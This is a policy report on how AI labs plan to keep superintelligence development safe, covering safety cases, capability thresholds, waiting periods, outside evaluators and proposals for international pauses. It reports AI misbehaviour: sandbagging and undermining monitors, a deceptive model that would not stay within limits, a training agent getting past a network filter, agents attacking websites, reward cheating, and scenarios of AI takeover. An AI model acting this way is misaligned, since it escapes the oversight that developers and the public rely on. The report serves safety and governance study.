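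For a training run, the main claim might be that the model will not harm anyone outside the lab. The developer could support this by arguing that the model is unlikely to try, that monitors would notice in time if it did, and that the isolated computers it runs on would contain it. Each part needs its own evidence, such as the results of repeated attempts to break out of those computers. A reviewer who disagrees then has to say which part is wrong, which is more useful than arguing in general about whether AI is safe.

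OpenAI proposed safety cases for training in September 2026 but called them an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They recommend checking the training data for tasks that reward cheating, hiding models' reasoning from the automated graders, and limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training must stop. They also recommend a live monitor that can pause the run and records that nobody can alter afterwards.

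By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts the September proposals would be enough but thinks they would be "miles ahead" of current practice if OpenAI carried them out in full.

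OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make these arguments as rigorous as the ones for aircraft or nuclear power stations, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable. Engineers can multiply known failure rates when parts fail independently, so three independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in a thousand. But a model clever enough to defeat one safeguard is more likely to defeat the others, so the risk of all three failing could be close to one in ten.

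A model might also corrupt the evidence used to judge its safety. In a 2024 sketch of possible safety cases, Anthropic imagined a situation in which developers could not rule out that a model could deliberately underperform on tests or undermine monitoring. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would then support the safety case only if the developers had separate evidence that the model had performed as well as it could.

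### Whether a trusted model can align its successor

All these methods get harder as the difference between people and models grows. The labs' main answer, which the Superalignment team gave in 2023, is to have the best model they trust help align the next one. Pachocki says working on alignment with an automated researcher is one of OpenAI's highest priorities.

In a small test of this step, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought Opus to 65% on an audit of all ten faults. The released version of Opus, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

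The result is encouraging, but the two models are very close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index and Opus 4.8 scores 158, a gain that takes the industry about seven weeks at its recent pace. The early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, and the study judged Sonnet by the same audit score that Sonnet was trying to raise. The study also didn't test whether the improvement would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. Pachocki warns that under such training, a model whose reasoning seems aligned can learn to distort that reasoning when its goals are hard enough to reach.

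Critics say the plan is circular. A lab wants a trusted model to align its successor because people can't check the successor. But people may also be unable to check whether the trusted model did that work honestly and well. If the trusted model has a subtle fault, it could fail to notice the same fault in its successor or even pass it on deliberately. Amodei shares part of this concern. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he says AI is incredibly valuable for alignment research but "we may not be able to trust the work". He also says Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision.

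The usual reply is that people only have to verify a model slightly more capable than they are, which then helps them verify the next, and so on. When Burns and colleagues tried this with intermediate models, it helped a lot with chess puzzles, slightly with language tests and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

Taking smaller steps also means taking more of them, which gives failures more chances to occur. If each model has a 95% chance of passing on its alignment intact, the chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten generations is only 60%. That chance rises to 95% if an independent check catches nine in ten failures and the developer fixes them before continuing, or to 78% if the check catches only half. As with Yann LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, the plan can tolerate failures as long as a check from outside the chain of models catches most of them.

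OpenAI has sometimes caught failures in this way. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model exposed problems that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI withdrew the model, built new tests based on those problems and then restored some access. Later, the company was right to test even a small update, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release after finding it more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra.

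Such checks are less independent than they could be. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research and monitored it for cheating, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the simulated conversations and judged them. If Claude models share a blind spot, none of these checks would reveal it. A lab could use another company's models, human experts and interpretability tools to make shared mistakes less likely. It would also have to test groups of models, because Anthropic has found that teams of AI agents produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents do. A superintelligence made of many copies could therefore misbehave even if each copy passed tests on its own.

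The reply based on small steps also requires checks to stay reliable as models improve, but Pachocki expects the current ones to become less reliable. He says that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In November he said that AI-driven advances in training could begin to outpace monitoring and safety as soon as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). He also doubts that researchers can soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalise without help from more powerful AI. People would then need stronger models to help develop the theory they need for deciding whether to trust such models.

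The plan could still work. People can often check a proof or an experiment that they could not have come up with, so an untrusted model could contribute to a theory that people can trust, but they would need time to check its work. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, wants aligned AI systems to help people monitor and contain misaligned ones. He thinks people will lose control of AI on the current path. Mowshowitz interprets Barak's alternative as one that would work only with a cap on how fast AI improves.

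## How labs plan to limit speed and capability

A cap on AI progress can limit how capable models become, or how quickly each one helps build the next. Labs already require particular safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of ability. On 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both proposed limits that would go further and apply to the whole industry.

### Capability thresholds

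The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the idea behind the existing policies. A developer promises to have certain safeguards ready if a model has a certain ability, and to delay release or development until those safeguards are ready. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help. People can agree on what a lab should do in such a case even if they disagree about how soon it will happen.

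OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to GPT-6 Astra. Under the April 2025 edition, a model counts as "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It counts as "Critical" if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The framework requires safeguards before the release of a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development.

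OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. The company began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities.

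The threshold changed how OpenAI developed and sold Astra but did not keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI defined the threshold, ran the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough, so outsiders can't easily tell how strict the process was.

Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI includes this change in his list of Anthropic's broken principles, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A less careful lab might overtake one that paused alone, which is a good reason for the change. But the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months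 apart, so Anthropic may seldom have a large enough lead to pause.

### What the labs stopped in 2026

Both companies nevertheless halted some of their work later in the year. The table draws on their own posts and on reports by Axios, Reuters and the Press Trust of India.

| When (2026) | What stopped | What it did not stop |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned run, until 28 August | The release of GPT-6 Astra from 3 September |
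| By 31 August | Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning | The release of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September |
| Late September | OpenAI's training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models |
| October | The planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
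| November to at least January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, and the release of Fable 5.2 on 9 November |

Reports differ on what caused OpenAI's September pause. According to the Press Trust of India, it followed an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

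The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling a release protects the public from direct use of a model, but doesn't by itself stop the lab from using that model to help build a better one.

Anthropic's delay affects an earlier stage, pretraining. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It now requires its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that staff also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, and that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models. The smaller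 research projects will recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

### The two proposals

Amodei began arguing for a slower pace in September. His reasons were that AI had started to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months, more capable agents with the same faults could build a lasting network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

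His September essay proposed placing independent evaluators in every frontier lab, then having companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and then negotiating with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The November essay outlined American legislation based on the plan. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own statement a few hours later.

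| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What they would limit | How soon a new model may help build the next, and what a lab may do without adequate safeguards | How far superintelligence may exceed people |
| Measure of capability | Thresholds that a government agency would set | Perplexity, alongside other evaluations |
| Waiting period | 60 to 90 days, which the agency could extend | None |
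| Enforcement | The agency could block training or use | Not specified |
| First step | A 14-day wait and delayed pretraining at Anthropic | Publication of OpenAI's perplexity figures |

Amodei's rules would cover companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally, and before releasing it, and would have to make serious incidents public. A government agency, or a third party it licensed, would test and audit the models. Evaluators inside each company, with nearly the same access as employees, would check its safety practices.

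The remaining two of his five principles are the waiting period and safeguards tied to capability. According to Mynavi News, the authorities could block a model that reached a certain level of capability without meeting the matching safety and security standards. Audits would let them stop a model that turned out to be dangerous, but under these standards they could stop one even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

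Amodei's plan sets no ceiling on capability, so a lab that kept meeting the standards and observing the waits could eventually build a system of any ability. OpenAI proposes that there should always be a ceiling, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. It argues that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. But its statement gives no number and leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. Some members of Congress want to ban AI that people can't control, but neither company supports such a ban.

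On 22 November Pachocki described how a first limit might work. Developers would agree not to go beyond a set perplexity score and other measurements until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone, which The Vanguard USA quotes, is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions. He did not propose a score or a date for the first limit.

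### How much a wait would slow a lab

Suppose a lab finishes a new frontier model every 120 days and each model immediately starts working on its successor. If that work stopped completely during a waiting period, the wait would have the following effect.

| Wait | Length of cycle | Increase | New models a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | | 3.0 |
| 14 days | 134 days | 12% | 2.7 |
| 60 days | 180 days | 50% | 2.0 |
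| 90 days | 210 days | 75% | 1.7 |

These are the largest possible delays, because the lab's researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. If they worked half as fast with it as they would with the new one, they would do 45 days' worth of work during a 90-day wait. The successor would arrive 45 days late, an increase of 38%. The 14-day wait would delay it by only a week, or 6%. A lab that already spends two weeks testing each model before its researchers use it might lose no time from the 14-day wait.

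A fixed wait between model generations matters more if AI research gets faster. If a research cycle takes 30 days, a 90-day wait could make each cycle four times as long. Even if a model could design and train its successor instantly, a lab could produce only about four generations a year with a 90-day wait, or 26 with a 14-day wait. In the simple model of compounding research, each doubling of efficiency can take less time than the last, but a fixed wait would keep those times from shrinking towards zero.

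Amodei's 60 to 90 days would therefore be a significant obstacle to runaway self-improvement, while Anthropic's 14 days would be a weak one. Amodei calls the 14-day rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. A longer wait would set a lab back further if its rivals did not wait too. With a 90-day wait, a company with a three-month lead could lose all of it in a single cycle. At 14 days, losing that lead would take more than six cycles, or over two years.

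A lab could also comply with the rule and still get most of the benefit the rule is meant to delay. The legal wait would apply to substantially more capable models, so a lab might make many small improvements, each too small to trigger the wait. It could also improve the software around an older model or give the model more computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the abilities and risks of AI systems increasingly come from this surrounding software and added computation.

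Anthropic's exemption for safety research leaves another gap. During the 14 days, the company may use a new model for alignment and security work once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. Research into why AI agents fail to notice their own mistakes, for example, could make future agents safer, but it could also make them better at long tasks, including AI research. No rule can cleanly classify such a project as either safety or capabilities research.

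### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not said anyone will check which jobs use a new model during the 14 days, or publish a record of those jobs. Such a check seems feasible because Anthropic controls the computers the model runs on. The company could log every use and let an evaluator inspect the log, though the evaluator would find it much harder to judge what each job was for.

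METR is the first evaluator with the access this would need. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require it to remove information in a few narrow categories, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

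METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they contain. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to be financially independent and expert enough to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model is only pretending to be aligned.

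Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a security consultant, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get whole teams of examiners, and that six people can't audit a frontier lab. Whether six are enough depends partly on how common violations are. Suppose staff run 10,000 jobs with a new model in two weeks, and 1% of them break the rule. If the six evaluators each read 50 jobs chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only five jobs break the rule, the chance is 14%. The team could improve its odds by starting with the jobs that use the most computation.

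Keeping evaluators independent is harder, because a lab chooses its own and can end the arrangement. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later became more flexible. METR wants prompt publication and private interviews with staff. Amodei's proposed law would require labs to have evaluators, which should make it harder for a lab to get rid of a critical one. The law would help more if the government also chose or paid the evaluators.

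### Perplexity as a legal limit

Perplexity has some advantages over tests of ability as a basis for limits. A lab can measure it during pretraining and stop a run at an agreed score, before anyone has used the finished model. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computation would miss. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric for limiting progress, and a colleague of hers who thinks it is much better than computation alone.

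The main weakness of a limit based on perplexity is that it misses the gains from reasoning training. If the labs had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have done little to restrain most of OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.2. Any legal limit would therefore need other tests as well, and OpenAI accepts this. But models can recognise those tests and developers can train for them, which are the problems that make perplexity attractive as a measure.

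A lab could also change its score. To make scores comparable, an agency could give every lab the same secret text and measure the loss per character, so that differences between tokenizers wouldn't matter. A lab could still keep most code out of the pretraining data, score worse on the test, and teach the model to program later.

Mowshowitz suggests that, at first, comparing models from the same developer matters more than comparing developers with each other. A regulator could therefore limit how much each lab's score may fall in a year. Labs could still easily avoid the limit through later training, but the regulator would not have to decide whether a score of 0.75 at one company is equivalent to 0.70 at another.

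OpenAI's condition for passing the first limit also needs a test. Researchers could plant examples of misbehaviour and count how many a monitor catches. A high score would be encouraging, but the examples they think of may be easier to catch than those a model would conceal. OpenAI concedes that interpreting the standards will always require some judgement, so who makes that judgement may matter as much as the choice of metric.

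Mowshowitz says Anthropic prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific alternative to perplexity. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that any legal trigger based on a model's characteristics may quickly go out of date, and that regulators could struggle to update it. They would instead regulate the large companies that build frontier AI, as governments regulate banks and insurers. Amodei's plan partly takes this approach, because it would require every company near the frontier to accept evaluators and assess risks, whatever its latest model scored.

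### Who could order a lab to stop

In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut off two frontier models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*, the workaround was to ask the model to fix insecure code, which revealed flaws that an attacker could exploit. Older models could find the same flaws. Both models were still unavailable about a week later. The episode shows that officials can act within hours and without a new law, but also with little technical basis and no agreed way to settle the dispute.

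Amodei now wants an agency that could block a model under clear procedures. Anthropic had earlier asked Congress for something much weaker. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Tech Trenches says the November essay doesn't cite a sponsor or text for a law that would include the speed limit.

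The draft bill would also have overridden some state safety laws, and Anthropic later said it would change that part. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every AI regulation. Liability would give a lab some reason to avoid exploiting gaps in the rules, but only if the lab would still exist to pay damages and someone could trace the harm to its decisions.

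### The White House Accord and the labs outside

The closest thing to an industry agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and Brockman signed for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to the Hindustan Times article *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

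The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and to prevent them from accidentally hacking other systems. An internal team and then an independent auditor must check that these controls work, and a committee of the company's board must oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

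The accord does not require any lab to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." However, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which governments might later turn into law. Altman has suggested perplexity as a topic for those meetings. Competitors that agreed to limit their pace would face legal risk, and Amodei says the government would have to exempt them from antitrust law (Infobae, *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció*, 2026).

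Other labs have supported the general idea of slowing down more readily than any particular limit. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's September essay, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators too. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding them would not stop a lab from using its unreleased models to build better ones, the problem that Amodei's waiting period addresses.

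Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons. When OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Hindustan Times found no comparable figures from any other lab. Google DeepMind researchers and Microsoft's AI chief criticised the measure. OpenAI and Anthropic could still begin with an agreement between themselves, but each would risk losing ground to Google, xAI or Meta if the agreement lasted long.

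A federal law would solve that problem for American companies, but not for Chinese ones. China's state-run Global Times described the September essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and keep the country out of global AI governance. Amodei wants to maintain the American lead with stricter chip controls while the two governments negotiate. He thinks a shared speed limit on self-improvement is only just possible, and compares it to the SALT treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

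Those treaties worked partly because each side could count the other's missile silos from space, but nobody can see a training run that way. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a pretrained model, anyone can measure the model's perplexity, but by then the company has already built it and may have a better one it hasn't released. Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they recommend that governments start developing technology that would let countries check each other's compliance without trusting each other.

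## Objections to the labs' plans

Anthropic and OpenAI want to slow the approach to superintelligence, but neither has given up building it. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down does nothing about the danger. That is true only if researchers can't use the extra time to learn how to control a superintelligent system.

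### The case against building it yet

The best-known argument for stopping is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Developers train models instead of designing them, and training rewards good behaviour whatever aims produced it. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were rich in energy. People later invented sweeteners that satisfy this taste but have no calories. Once it had more options, a model that behaved well throughout training could also do something its developers never wanted.

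Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with almost any aims would have a use for energy, materials and computers, and a reason to stop people from switching it off. They expect it to win any conflict. Developers could test their methods only on systems that can't take over. If those methods failed on the first system that could, there might be nobody left to correct the mistake.

Critics dispute each step. Training might give a model aims close enough to the intended ones, for example, or several AI systems might keep one another in check. But the argument doesn't have to be certain to support a halt. Someone who gives four independent steps an 80% chance each still gets a 41% chance of disaster. Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin,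 *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Part of his evidence is that models learn to pursue high scores, and some learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and that governments should stop people from publishing research into more efficient methods.

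In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The statement defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*.

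Tens of thousands of people have signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Miotti also names Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump; Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Such different people can agree more easily on a short statement, but this one leaves open how to measure a scientific consensus or enforce the ban. Some legislators have begun to work on these questions. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026, and Senator Sanders and Representative Casar have announced one in the United States.

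### How Plan A would work

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, released a more detailed alternative, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends a course of action called Plan A and tests it by describing year by year how it might go. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay it until 2040.

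The two countries, and then the rest of the world, would first declare what AI computing they have. They would pause all new training runs, probably with inspections to confirm that data centres were only running existing models, according to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*. After long negotiations, training would resume under joint rules. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the four principles behind those rules:

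- Governments would prohibit the rapid progress that could come from automated AI research.
- Data centres that train frontier models would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Those that serve customers could stay private.
- Companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, so that no single project had an overwhelming lead.
- If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added since signing it, for instance with kill switches.

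The AI Futures Project calls the last arrangement "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. A country that broke the deal would lose the chips it needed to benefit from doing so.

Publishing research would let each country see what the other was doing and let outside scientists look for dangerous methods. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, in which neither side has to worry that the other is cutting corners. China would also gain access to the methods of the leading American labs, which is a reason for it to sign and for the United States to hesitate.

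Publication also conflicts with what Yudkowsky and Soares want, because a secret project could copy the world's best methods. hardlyworking1 notes that the risk of someone secretly building superintelligence grows the longer a pause lasts. Under Plan A, however, the legal projects would keep advancing with far more chips, so a hidden group with 100,000 chips would be a smaller threat than if everyone else had stopped.

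### If the deal breaks down

A more serious criticism, from Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, is that computing power could keep accumulating while the deal held back its use for AI research. Even if spending on chips stayed the same, it would buy about 80 times as much computation in 2040 as in 2029 if the amount each dollar buys kept growing at the recent rate of 1.49-fold a year. If the deal then collapsed, the race to superintelligence could be much faster than if there had been no deal.

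How much this matters depends on how dangerous the world would be without a deal. Suppose Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover to 2% if it holds, but a collapse raises the risk to 50%. Someone who thinks the risk without a deal is 10% should support Plan A only if the chance of collapse is below about 17%. If they think the risk is 45%, that threshold rises to about 90%.

The AI Futures Project knows about the problem and proposes the kill switches to address it. But the switches would have to work during a crisis, when both governments had the strongest reasons to disable them. If one country secretly protected its own chips and could still destroy its rival's, it would have more to gain from breaking the deal than it does now.

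Another objection is that the pause might not produce much useful alignment research. In Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, Scott Alexander quotes the economics blogger Nicholas Decker, who compares alignment with aviation safety. Engineers made aircraft safer by fixing particular faults as they appeared, and Decker doubts that they could have prepared for flying saucers.

Alexander replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker, who behaves well because they beat him when he doesn't. The demons conclude that he is safe and plan to make a million copies of him, each with superhuman strength. The story shows why good behaviour in a weak system may be poor evidence about a strong one. But it doesn't show that researchers could learn how to make the strong one safe before building it. The case for Plan A is better if researchers can build slightly stronger systems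 one at a time and study each thoroughly, which the plan would give them time to do.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

The danger from authoritarian states is a strong argument against the United States stopping alone. It is a weaker argument against a deal that includes China, although such a deal may not be achievable. Amodei thinks a shared speed limit on self-improvement is barely possible, and Plan A would require both countries to accept far more intrusive checks for over a decade.

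The second reason applies less to a ban on superintelligence than to a ban on AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that people could keep using today's models, which could still transform science and medicine. But about 60 million people die each year, so if more powerful AI could prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean about 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. Reducing the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, however, would save an average of 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, about as many as more powerful AI would save in 13 years. On these numbers, the benefits justify going ahead only if a delay would do very little to reduce the risk.

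Much therefore depends on Amodei's third reason, and some of his staff are less confident than he is. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, personally puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?*, Singh reports Hubinger as saying that the company is trying its best but has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

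Christiano's position falls between Amodei's and that of the supporters of a ban. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano favours pausing improvements in frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. He also worries that if a lab built a very powerful model and only then slowed down, someone could steal the model or the methods behind it. That is a good reason to pause before the most dangerous stage, while a leak would do less harm.

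### Who would end up in charge

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus* that people could lose control of the world even if the labs solve alignment. In his example, a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and invest its money better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Managers who insist on approving everything only slow the company down, so competition pushes them to stop. If this happens across the economy and then in government, people could lose their authority without any AI rebelling or anyone planning it.

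Ball rejects the idea that citizens should lose their rights to a more intelligent machine, arguing that they don't lose them when a neighbour has better judgement. He says many people in the industry privately regard this outcome as inevitable, including some who hate the idea.

Critics call the willingness to let AI take charge "handoverism". *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes two things the word can cover. In a trust handoff, people give AI systems enough ability and access to plausibly take over if the systems tried. In a decision handoff, AI systems in practice make the most important choices about society. People may still have the right to refuse, but they nearly always agree. An official who has to approve 480 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has one minute for each, and is unlikely to overrule many of them.

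The dispute became public on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. An old Anthropic slide had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Amodei replied the same day that people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished governing the world from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he often wants AI to do more. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

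Amodei's distinction is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Ball, whose argument is about what happens when people hand over thousands of ordinary tasks. A government could let elected politicians decide every law and still depend on AI to write the options, predict their effects and carry them out. Amodei accepts that society may want to slow or stop some kinds of automation, including fully automated AI research.

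Other researchers have also rejected a handover. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, disavows the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz. But Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Leike hopes to build a model that people would trust more than themselves to do alignment research. That would come close to a trust handoff in the field where a mistake might be hardest to reverse. Boaz Barak of OpenAI also wants people to stay in control, with aligned AI monitoring other AI systems.

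Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has made "AI Handoff" a priority. Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines the term as the process by which people hand significant decision-making power to AI systems. Mowshowitz says the group wants labs to report to the government how much of their research they have automated. Such reports would help officials notice a gradual handoff, since there may be no single moment when anyone decides to give up control.

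Mowshowitz thinks the labs have no real alternative to a handover. In his view, most of their leaders know that people don't want one, and they hope someone will find a better answer later, perhaps with AI's help. Every other plan he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. OpenAI says it would rather not build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and it asks every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Its proposed ceiling on capability is also a more direct response to Ball than better alignment would be. However, OpenAI gives no test for deciding when people have lost control, and without one it could easily break its commitment by accident.

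A few people openly support a handover. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in a guest post for Forethought, argues that people should leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on moral questions and change their values when they find good arguments. Such systems might correct moral errors that people would otherwise make permanent. But people would first have to recognise a system with better moral judgement than their own, and if it later reasoned its way to something terrible, they might have no way to stop it.

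Keeping AI under human control would still leave the problem of which people control it. In Burg and Jekielek's *The Few Dominating AI Could Wield Insane Concentration Of Power* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warns that whoever controlled an army of superintelligences could control the country. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry has discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs".

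### Outside assessments of the labs

The Future of Life Institute also publishes the AI Safety Index. In the Winter 2025 edition, released that December, a panel of outside experts graded eight AI companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
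| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

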